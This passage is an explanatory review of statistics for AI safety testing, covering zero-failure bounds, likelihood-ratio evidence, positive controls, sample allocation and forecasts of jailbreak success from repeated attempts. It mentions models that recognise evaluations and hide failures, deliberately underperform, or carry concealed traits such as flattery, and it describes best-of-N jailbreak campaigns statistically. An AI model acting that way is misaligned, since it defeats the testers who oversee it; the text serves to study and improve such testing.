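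A test of 520 prompts with no failures can therefore put a useful upper limit on one model's failure rate and still be far too small to rank two models. Comparing two clean results doesn't rank the models either. If one model has no failures in 520 samples and another has none in 2,100, the second model's upper bound is lower only because it was tested on more samples. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that comparisons of medical treatments based on the rule of three can be incoherent.

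### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Even when false certification is kept below 5 percent, more than 5 percent of the models that pass can be bad. Suppose nine in ten candidate models are bad and fail 1 percent of the time, while the rest fail 0.01 percent of the time. About 31 percent of the models that get through 299 samples without a failure will be bad, because most of the candidates were bad to start with.

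Kaur therefore asks how far a result should move the odds that a model is unsafe. She compares the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and fails at a rate p_u with the hypothesis that it is acceptably safe and fails at a lower rate, r × p_u. She usually sets r at 0.5 because, she says, safety reports claim a halved failure rate more often than any other improvement.

The measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its chance if the model is safe. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean result on n independent samples, it is

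Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r × p_u)]^n.

With 520 samples and an unsafe rate of 1 percent, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it's unsafe at about 7 percent. With an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50 to 44 percent. Kaur also expresses evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The evidence is 3.78 bits in the first case and 0.38 bits in the second.

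The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 1/(L × prior odds). For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 0.01. The table gives the number of samples needed for this and other standards, assuming throughout that the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

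| Standard | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model has under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Clean result cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Clean result cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 80% chance of detecting the halved rate (per model) | 3,679 | about 37,000 | about 371,000 |

Finally, Kaur assumes that every tester has a limit, N, on the number of independent samples, and takes 100,000 as an example. The most that one result can shift the odds within the limit is what she calls the evidential ceiling. For a threshold τ, a clean result can be strong enough only if the unsafe rate is above roughly

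p_min = −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)].

Testing 100,000 samples can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is at least 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. Cutting the odds a hundredfold requires a rate of about one in 11,000. Kaur concludes that, for rarer failures, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The likelihood ratio for a single failure in n samples is (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r × p_u)]^(n − 1). Comparing this with the ratio for a clean result shows which result would be stronger evidence. These are Kaur's figures for 520 samples.

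| Unsafe rate | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards safe | 2.77 bits towards safe |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards safe | 0.88 bits towards safe |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards safe | 0.63 bits towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safe | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13 percent here. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At twice that rate, 0.27 percent, one failure favours neither hypothesis, and above that it favours the safer one. For example, at an unsafe rate of 1 percent, the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 samples and the safe one between two and three times, so a single failure fits the safe model better.

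A failure is still not reassuring to someone who wants to know whether the model can produce a certain output at all, which Kaur treats as a separate question. If a procedure wrongly reports a reproducible failure once in 1,000 times, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1,000. A clean result barely changes those odds when failures are rare.

### How well the premises hold

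The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. Her conclusions depend on the premises, and some are sturdier than others.

The limit of 100,000 samples makes more sense as a limit on *independent* samples than on spending. It looks low as a spending limit, because 100,000 samples cost $1,000 at the earlier illustration's price of one cent each, and Angell and colleagues drew 31 times as many from each of their models. But their samples came from only 313 requests, and samples that share a request or a template carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The next section measures this loss.

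Independence can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. If it then behaves well throughout, every sample has the same cause, and drawing more samples adds almost no information. Kaur argues that this would tighten her limit, since testers could learn no more from the whole test than from that one shared pattern of behaviour.

The failure rate in these formulas is the rate at which the judge reports failures, so changing the judge can change the rate even when the model stays the same. A judge that also counts borderline answers will report more failures, which can raise a category's failure rate above p_min. A result with no failures then covers borderline answers as well as serious ones, which is useful if the two tend to occur together.

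A judge that misses failures makes a clean result look better than it is. When a drug trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6 percent of the jailbreaks that people had identified. If a judge missed failures at random at that rate, flagging none in 520 responses would give an upper bound of 0.75 percent on the real failure rate, rather than 0.57 percent.

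False alarms matter more for the crossing point, because one failure can outweigh a clean result only if it is real. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that judges that look for telltale phrases catch about 90 percent of real failures by modern models but also flag about 30 percent of harmless responses. If one response in 100 is a real failure, only about 3 percent of such a judge's flags are correct. A person should confirm a flagged failure before anyone enters it into Kaur's formula.

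Setting r at 0.5 makes the two models hard to tell apart. At an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent, a tenfold shift then takes 4,602 clean samples, compared with 2,302 if the alternative to an unsafe model is one that never fails. No value of r below 0.5 saves more than about half the samples, so very rare failures still need very large tests.

The crossing point is more sensitive to the assumed ratio between the two models' failure rates. If the safe model fails a hundredth as often as the unsafe one, the crossing point for 520 samples rises from 0.13 to 0.45 percent. A single very rare failure is then worth up to 6.6 bits, whereas in Kaur's table its value approaches one bit. A single failure can therefore count for much more in a test of whether a model is a hundred times as safe than in a test of whether it is twice as safe.

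A real model could have any failure rate, not just one of two. Spreading belief over all rates allows for this but requires a choice of starting belief, or prior, which matters a good deal when there are no failures to outweigh it. After 520 clean samples, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 0.19 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives 0.10 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever real information is available, and warns that cautious-looking 95 percent bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. The measured failure rates of a new model's predecessors would be an obvious starting point, though a change in training could make them misleading.

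### One campaign, one trial

Kaur extends the argument to attackers who adapt. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The evidence from an unsuccessful campaign, in bits, is the size of

log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)].

Suppose the attacker breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely against a safe model, so it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the attacker breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign is only one and a half times as likely against a safe model and provides about 0.58 bits. If the attacker breaks 90 percent of both, it provides no evidence. These rates are illustrative; Kaur didn't measure them.

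A tester therefore can't judge from the attack success rate alone how much an unsuccessful attack proves. In the first two cases, the attacker succeeds equally often against unsafe models, but it takes more than five unsuccessful campaigns in the second case to provide as much evidence as one in the first.

Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to supply 3.17 bits of evidence if the unsafe model fails 0.1 percent of the time and the safe one fails half as often. One campaign needs far fewer trials but may cost more. At one cent a sample, 4,400 prompts cost $44, while the campaign's seven hours of expert time cost $350 at an invented wage of $50 an hour. At those prices, the campaign is cheaper if the unsafe model fails on fewer than about one in 8,000 prompts. The comparison is loose because the benchmark measures how often a model fails, while the campaign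 tests whether a determined attacker can break it.

An expert who sends 100 probes, choosing each one after seeing the last response, has completed one trial, because the probes aren't independent. For a second trial, a different person, or the same program with a different random seed, has to start again without the first attacker's notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way for testers to misuse her method in their own favour is to count probes as trials.

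The same rule applies to Anthropic's 2025 bounty, in which no participant fully broke the prototype. Each person's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it included thousands of queries. If 200 people (an invented number) had made serious, independent efforts, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5 percent for similar people making a similar effort. Among 10,000 such attackers, up to about 150 might succeed.

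**From single attempts to a campaign.** Testers of AI agents often have clean results on single steps and want to know the risk from a long campaign. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues of whether two Gemini 1.0 models could carry out a four-stage task. Each model tried each stage ten times, from a prepared starting point, and failed every time.

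If every stage has the same success rate, 40 tries without a success put that rate at no more than 8.8 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. The chance of passing all four stages in a row is then at most 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. If every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, a run of four successes could end at any of 166 points in a campaign of 169 attempts at single stages. Multiplying 166 by the chance of four successes in a row gives a total risk of at most just under 1 percent. A computer-assisted proof extends the 1 percent limit to 185 attempts. But if the agent keeps its progress after each setback, the same 40 tries support that limit for only ten attempts.

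Both figures require the success rate at each stage to stay under its limit whatever has already happened in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can violate this requirement. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 1 percent of campaigns, and attempts at both stages of a task succeed when it holds and fail otherwise. Testing the stages separately would show a 1 percent success rate for each, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the real chance is 1 in 100. The stage-by-stage test can't detect this dependence between stages or show that the prepared starting points resemble the situations an agent reaches by itself.

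### Why the attacker needs testing too

An unsuccessful campaign may mean that the model is robust or that the attacker is weak. To tell these apart, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Running the same campaign against the control gives an estimate of q₁. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report such tests for their monitoring systems, and cites Anthropic, which deliberately trains misaligned models to see whether its safeguards catch them.

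In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale positive controls for hidden behaviours rather than jailbreaks. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 concealed traits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the trait. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0 percent with the best added tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

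Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, an unsuccessful run would provide only 0.63 bits of evidence at the lower rate and 1.25 at the higher. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the developers had trained the control. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. A tester who used only the easiest type would badly overestimate what an unsuccessful audit proves about a model that hides its behaviour better.

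Repeating the audit doesn't necessarily help. With ordinary chat access, the agent found a trait concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one type of model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Five unsuccessful runs would almost rule out the first trait, but they would occur about 72 percent of the time even if the model had the second. A positive control therefore has to resemble the failure that the tester is worried about. It should also respond to testing as the target would. If the target hides its failures when it recognises an evaluation and the control doesn't, the control will give too high a value for q₁.

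The tester also needs q₀, and estimating it requires models known to be acceptable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that underperform on purpose, a red team built three harmless models with suspicious-looking quirks, such as frequent double negatives, to see whether the investigators would wrongly flag them. Kaur considers q₀ the harder rate to estimate and suggests using an upper bound when it can't be estimated directly.

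Controls also add to the cost, because a few campaigns give only a rough estimate of either rate. Suppose an attacker succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against an unsafe control and in one of ten against a safe one. These results match the 90 and 10 percent in Kaur's example, but the lower 95 percent confidence limit for q₁ is 61 percent and the upper limit for q₀ is 39 percent. With those cautious values, an unsuccessful campaign against the target provides about 0.6 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. At $350 a campaign, the 20 control campaigns would cost $7,000, not including any tests of the target.

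## Dividing a budget between more probes and more samples

The 100,000 samples that Kaur takes as a limit could come from 100,000 probes sampled once each or from ten probes sampled 10,000 times each. The first design gives a good estimate of the average failure rate but almost no information about any particular probe, whereas the second measures ten probes precisely and gives little information about the average. If each new probe costs money, as each sample does, the best split also depends on the two prices.

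### The cheapest way to measure an average

Suppose a tester wants the average failure rate over a large population of probes, such as all the ways a fraudster might ask for help. The tester picks K probes at random, draws n samples from each and averages the grades. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

variance = B/K + W/(Kn).

B is the between-probe variance, which measures how much the failure probability p differs from one probe to another. W is the within-probe variance, the average of p(1 − p), which comes from the randomness of single responses. Taking more samples from the same probes reduces only W's contribution to the variance of the estimate, while adding probes reduces the contributions of both B and W.

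The probes and samples together cost K × (b + ns), where b is the cost of making a probe, as before, and s is the cost of one graded sample (t + j in the earlier equation). Multiplying this cost by the variance cancels K:

(b + ns) × (B + W/n) = bB + sW + nsB + bW/n.

The smaller this product, the less it costs to reach any given precision. Only the last two terms depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is lowest where they are equal, which gives

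n = √[(b/s) × (W/B)].

Suppose a probe costs $1 and a graded sample costs one cent. Suppose also that the average failure rate is 0.05 and the between-probe variance is 0.005, so p typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points. When every grade is 0 or 1, the between-probe variance and W add up to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so W is 0.0425. The best n is then √(100 × 8.5), or about 29. The table shows what $1,000 buys at these prices.

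| Samples per probe | Probes | Total samples | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 909 | 9,090 | 0.32 |
| 29 | 775 | 22,475 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 0.75 |

A tester who drew one sample per probe would need almost six times the budget to match the precision of drawing 29 per probe. Choosing exactly 29 matters much less, since any number from 10 to 100 keeps the standard error within 15 percent of its minimum.

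The best n can change a lot with prices. If each sample is an agent episode costing $1, n falls to about 3. If each probe takes an hour of an expert's time, at a hypothetical $50, and samples still cost one cent, n rises to about 206.

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many measurements to take from each subject. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, recruiting a subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 as the best number of measurements per subject. The whole study costs 12,180 units with one measurement per subject, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight.

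### When new probes are free

If probes cost nothing, the formula gives n = 0, so the practical answer is one sample per probe. With a fixed total of T samples, the variance is (nB + W)/T, which grows with every extra sample per probe. In the illustration, drawing 1,000 samples from 40 probes instead of 1,000 probes raises the standard error from 0.69 to 1.29 points. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, derive the same one-sample rule for a different average, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same responses.

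Results from an ordinary benchmark also favour more probes over more samples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and attributes 72.2 percent of the variance to differences between questions in the same category. Asking each question three times does not reduce this variance. Dividing the budget better between questions and wordings roughly halved the error. Safety tests may benefit more from repeats, because a model that can answer a question correctly will usually do so every time, but its refusals may be much less consistent.

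However, one sample per probe can't show how failures are spread across probes. Oyama and colleagues make the related point that one response gives no estimate of the variance within a prompt. Measuring the spread across probes requires at least two samples per probe. The chance that both are failures is the average of p², which equals B plus the square of the average rate. In the illustration, a tester who samples each of 1,000 probes twice should expect seven or eight double failures, compared with two or three if every probe had the same failure probability.

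The tester can estimate the variances in the formula from a pilot of this kind, and a rough estimate is enough. If the estimated ratio W/B is wrong by a factor of four, n is half or double its best value, but the standard error rises only from 0.29 to 0.30 points.

The best design for estimating the average failure rate gives little information about individual probes. A probe with no failures in 29 samples could still fail up to 9.8 percent of the time. Someone who needs to know which probes are dangerous has to take more samples per probe (n) and accept fewer probes (K).

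### What related samples are worth

Samples from the same probe tend to agree because they share the same p. The usual measure of this agreement is the intracluster correlation, r, which *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Treating the samples from each probe as a cluster gives r = B/(B + W), or about 0.105 in the illustration.

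Writing the variance in terms of r gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates it:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of items in each cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information. In an example from Kaur, clusters of 25 items with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. They carry about 29 percent of their nominal information, so each cluster is worth a little over seven independent items. No cluster can be worth more than 1/r independent items, which is ten in this case, however many items the tester adds.

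The loss can be very large when a test draws many samples from few requests. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million samples from each model on 313 requests. If we assume r is 0.1, those samples would estimate the average failure rate over all requests of that kind only as precisely as about 3,130 independent samples, far below Kaur's limit of 100,000. However, the experiment was meant to find rare failures on each request, and every sample counts for that purpose.

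Different probes can be related too, because benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, as Kaur notes. If the 520 prompts in AdvBench came in clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 153. Using that number in the formula for a clean result would raise the upper bound from 0.57 percent to 1.9 percent, but Kaur advises against this shortcut because the design effect is only an approximation based on variances. She recommends models that represent the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial, which gives each cluster its own failure rate. The beta-binomial bound for this example is about 1.2 percent.

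A report can lose information by counting prompts when the model was sampled several times on each. The 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, is an example. It covers a test on 328 held-out prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt at temperature 1, or 1,640 in all.

The four flagged prompts are 1.2 percent of the 328 tested, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures don't include the share of responses that were harmful. With five samples per prompt, there were 1,640 responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of them were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case had the problem, which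 suggests strong correlation within prompts. The prompt-level figure also depends on the number of samples, since 50 per prompt would probably have flagged more prompts.

Kaur asks developers to publish the number of prompts, the number of samples per prompt, and the number of failures, counted in the same unit as the sample size. She also asks for the correlation within clusters and the effective sample size. Developers can calculate all of these from data they already have.

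### When the test set is the whole population

The calculations so far treat the probes as a random sample from a larger population. Sometimes a tester cares only about a particular list, such as 313 requests specified by a regulator. Once the tester has tried every request on the list, differences between requests cause no error in the estimated average for that list. More generally, when a tester samples K of the K₀ requests on a list, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-request part of the variance by 1 − K/K₀.

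Suppose the tester draws 29 samples for each of the 313 requests, with the same variances as in the illustration. The standard error is 0.22 points for the average over the list, but 0.45 points for the average over the wider population of similar requests. More samples per request can bring the first error as close to zero as the tester likes, but the second can't fall below 0.40 points with only 313 requests.

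*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* also describes a measurement for which repeats are worthwhile even when extra items are free. Unlike the noise in a simple average of failures, part of the noise in this measurement falls with the square of the number of repeats per item, so halving the number of items and doubling the repeats halves that part. The best design is therefore somewhere between one repeat on as many items as possible and many repeats on a few.

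When the list of probes is fixed, the tester can also give some probes more samples than others. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for a theory of capability to guide AI evaluations, adapts Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics. The tester first runs a small pilot on every question, then divides the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results.

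Suppose ten probes fail half the time and 90 fail 1 percent of the time. If the tester knew these rates, the rule would give about 358 of 10,000 samples to each of the ten and 71 to each of the 90. An equal split would need about 74 percent more samples to estimate the average failure rate as precisely.

The pilot can badly underestimate how much a probe's results vary when failures are rare. With ten pilot samples, a probe that fails 1 percent of the time will show no failures about 90 percent of the time. Its estimated standard deviation will then be zero, so it will get no more samples under the rule. About 81 of the 90 probes would drop out, so a tester worried about rare failures should guarantee every probe a minimum number of samples after the pilot.

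### Looking for one failure

A tester who only wants to know whether a failure exists needs to maximise the chance of seeing at least one. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) analyses this chance for an automated attack that tries many random variations of one request. Each variation is a probe, and each completion the model writes in response is a sample. The paper disputes the power law that other researchers have fitted to the attack's success rate.

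When a completion of a new variation costs the same as another completion of an old one, the best plan is to use each variation once. If p is the chance that a completion of a given variation is a failure, then the chance that M completions of one variation contain no failure is the average of (1 − p)^M over the possible variations. With M separate variations, the chance is (1 − average p)^M, which is never larger. The first chance can be larger because all M completions may go to a variation that doesn't elicit failures.

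Suppose one variation in ten produces a failure 20 percent of the time and the others never do. A tester who runs 50 completions has a 64 percent chance of seeing a failure by sampling 50 variations once each, a 37 percent chance by sampling five variations ten times each, and a 10 percent chance by sampling one variation 50 times.

However, a new variation can take more compute than another completion, because the model has to process each new prompt before it starts to write but can reuse that work for a repeat. Biroli calculated the best number of completions per variation from a fit to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

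| Extra cost of processing a new variation, in completions | Best number of completions per variation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 9.1 |

If the extra cost is below about 0.05 completions, one completion per variation is still best. With the same fitted values, if the extra cost is 1 completion, using four completions per variation instead of one cuts the total cost of reaching a given chance of success by about a quarter. If the extra cost is 4 completions, using nine instead of one cuts the total by about 60 percent.

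The extra cost of a new variation over a repeat depends mainly on the length of the prompt compared with the answer. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and answers are 500 tokens long (both figures are invented). Processing a 50-token request then costs as much as 0.02 completions, while processing a scripted conversation of 20,000 tokens costs as much as eight. An outside tester saves money on repeats only if the provider charges less for input it has already processed. Paying a judge for every completion reduces the advantage of repeats, because it raises the cost of a repeat relative to that of a new variation.

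The figures in the table shouldn't be carried over to other models. Biroli estimates that further completions start to bring diminishing returns at about two per variation for Llama-3.1-8B and about 15 for Gemma-2-9B, and none of the models tested had more than 9 billion parameters. The main judge is another reason for caution, since people who checked a sample of the Qwen responses it had flagged considered only 14 percent harmful. The best number of completions per variation for finding real failures could therefore be quite different. The advantage of separate variations at equal prices follows from the arithmetic alone and doesn't depend on the fit.

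Sampling each probe repeatedly can also save search effort. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report experiments with efficiency gains of up to two orders of magnitude.

Once a search has found a failure, the tester has a reason to sample that probe more. A single failure among 50 variations could come from a probe that causes failures 20 percent of the time or, by chance, from one that causes them once in 1,000 samples. Another 100 samples would cost $1 at the illustrative price and would nearly always distinguish the two, because the first probe should produce about 20 more failures and the second will usually produce none. The tester should leave the original failure out of the new count, since it was the reason for choosing the probe and would bias the estimate upwards.

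## Predicting large attack budgets from small ones

An attacker with a script can try each harmful request thousands of times. To measure that attacker's success rate directly, a tester has to make as many attempts. Researchers often run such tests on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Ten thousand attempts on each request would take 1.59 million samples and cost $15,900 at the illustrative price of one cent per sample, while a hundred attempts on each would cost $159. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to predict ASR@1,000 or ASR@10,000 from about 100 attempts per request.

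In each attempt, the attack produces a probe, usually a new variation of the request, and the tester samples and grades one model output. A request's failure probability p is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2025; first released in 2024) found that attack success under repeated attempts approximately follows a power law in the number of attempts, which is why success at large budgets might be predictable from small ones.

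### How unequal requests produce a power law

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by the same number. A single request's chance of staying unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it falls exponentially instead. With p at 0.01, the chance is 37 percent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 percent after 1,000.

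Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how a collection of such requests can still follow a power law. Let p be a request's chance of breaking on each attempt. After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have broken and most with p well below it haven't, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share halves each time the threshold drops tenfold, the unbroken share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law, even though each request follows its own exponential.

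More exactly, if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large N

average of (1 − p)^N ≈ constant × N^(−b).

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the average is exactly 1/(N + 1), or about 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after 100. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero. They state the law for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the unbroken share once most requests have broken.

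The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard requests the set contains. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so the set had no extremely hard requests to slow the rise.

### Extrapolating with a Beta distribution

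The best-tested shortcut is SABER, which Feng and colleagues introduced in January 2026. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so α becomes the exponent of the power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

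To estimate α and β, the tester counts the successes in n attempts on each request. Feng and colleagues fit these counts with the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count when p varies between requests and the outcome of each attempt depends on chance. The best estimates are the values of α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. Dividing each count by n and fitting a Beta distribution to the results would treat a noisy estimate, such as 0 out of 100, as an exact probability.

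Dividing the formula for N attempts by the same formula for n attempts cancels the bracketed constant. What remains is the "anchored" version, which starts from the measured ASR@n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose a tester measures ASR@100 at 40 percent and estimates α at 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, (100/10,000)^0.3 is about 0.25, so the unbroken share falls from 60 percent to about 15 percent and the predicted success rate is 85 percent. The prediction depends a good deal on α, since a value of 0.2 would give 76 percent and 0.4 would give 90 percent.

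The formula can also be turned round to find how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate, but the answer is then far more sensitive. In the same example, reaching 95 percent takes about 396,000 attempts per request if α is 0.3 and about 50,000 if it is 0.4. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the reverse.)

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They drew 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then gave SABER only 100 of them. As a baseline, they put each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This treats any request with no successes as unbreakable, so the predicted success rate can never exceed the share of requests that succeeded at least once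 in the sample.

The abstract gives SABER's average error in predicting ASR@1000 as 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, with the same baseline error. The abstract's figure is better supported, because the 12 errors listed in the results average 1.66.

Some predictions missed by more than the average. In the worst case, SABER predicted an attack success rate of 82.5 percent, and the true rate was 88.6. When attacks succeed on nearly every request, a small error in percentage points can be a large proportional error in the number of requests that still resist. For one attack on Llama, SABER predicted that 3.6 percent of requests would still resist after 1,000 attempts, but only 1.3 percent did. It underestimated the attacker in nine of the 12 combinations, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer relying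 on the forecast.

The average error in predictions for 1,000 attempts fell from 2.3 points when the tester had 50 attempts per request to 1.3 points with 200. But Feng and colleagues checked no predictions beyond 1,000 attempts. The example above, which predicts from 100 attempts to 10,000, goes ten times as far.

The exponent α also explains the reversal on GPT-4.1-mini mentioned earlier, where the weaker of two attacks took the lead by the fifteenth attempt. With HarmBench's judge, the fitted distributions imply that an attack called ADV-LLM succeeds on about 27 percent of single attempts and random text edits on about 15 percent. But α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random edits. After 1,000 attempts, the random edits had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM.

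### A spread of difficulty that makes the exponent drift

In September 2026, Biroli disputed the power law. He measures a request's difficulty as −ln p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and argues that difficulty follows a bell curve across requests, which makes p log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than any Beta distribution, because its density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore succeeds on a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before, so the exponent rises as the attack continues.

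His measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, show such a rise. The exponent was 0.33 around the 30th attempt, 0.49 around the 100th and 0.89 around the 3,000th. Ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the unbroken share at an exponent of 0.33 and cut it to about an eighth at 0.89.

Results from the first 100 attempts can be almost useless for telling the two distributions apart. The table compares the anchored formula from the example with a log-normal distribution chosen to match its success rate and exponent at 100 attempts. The median p in this illustration is 0.35 percent, and the spread is close to the one Biroli fitted for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

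| Attempts per request | Power law, α = 0.3 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 98% |

A Beta distribution with this α and this log-normal one also agree at ten attempts, where both give about 10 percent, but by 10,000 attempts the power law predicts about seven times as many unbroken requests. If Biroli is right, power-law forecasts will tend to underestimate the success of attackers who make many attempts, and a rising exponent could explain why SABER's errors tended to be underestimates.

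Biroli tested his model on 400 requests from AdvBench. He fitted it to results from at most 100 variations of each request, then compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 variations. Beyond the first 100 variations, its estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both AI models. A Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller AI model and 1.9 on the larger.

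This is good evidence that the exponent drifts, but it doesn't show that the log-normal method saves money. Biroli drew 300 completions of each variation for the fit, or 30,000 responses per request, while the run he was predicting needed only 10,000. A tester with 100 single responses per request would know far less about the hard requests, and nobody has shown that the log-normal curve would still predict better with so little data.

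The range of models is narrow too. Biroli's wider experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the run of 10,000 used only two of them, both Qwen models. That run also relied on variations that require access to the models' weights.

Another problem is that the judge's false alarms accumulate with repeated attempts. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked 97 responses that only his main judge had flagged and found that 2 were harmful. The far end of the success curve under that judge therefore largely reflects its mistakes. The log-normal model did even better when he repeated the test counting only responses that two judges both flagged. People also considered 88 percent of those responses harmful.

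### The requests with no successes

In the running example, 60 percent of requests have not broken after 100 attempts. Any request that first breaks between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt must come from this group, and the tester knows only that all 100 attempts on each of them failed.

Suppose each of these requests has a failure probability of 0.0002. After 10,000 attempts, about 86 percent of them will have broken, and the overall success rate will be 92 percent. If the probability is 0.00001 instead, fewer than 10 percent will have broken, and the overall rate will be 46 percent. In either case, a given request has at least a 98 percent chance of producing no failures in the first 100 attempts. A forecast therefore has to infer the hard requests' probabilities from the pattern among the easier ones, and the choice of a Beta or a log-normal curve determines how that pattern is extended.

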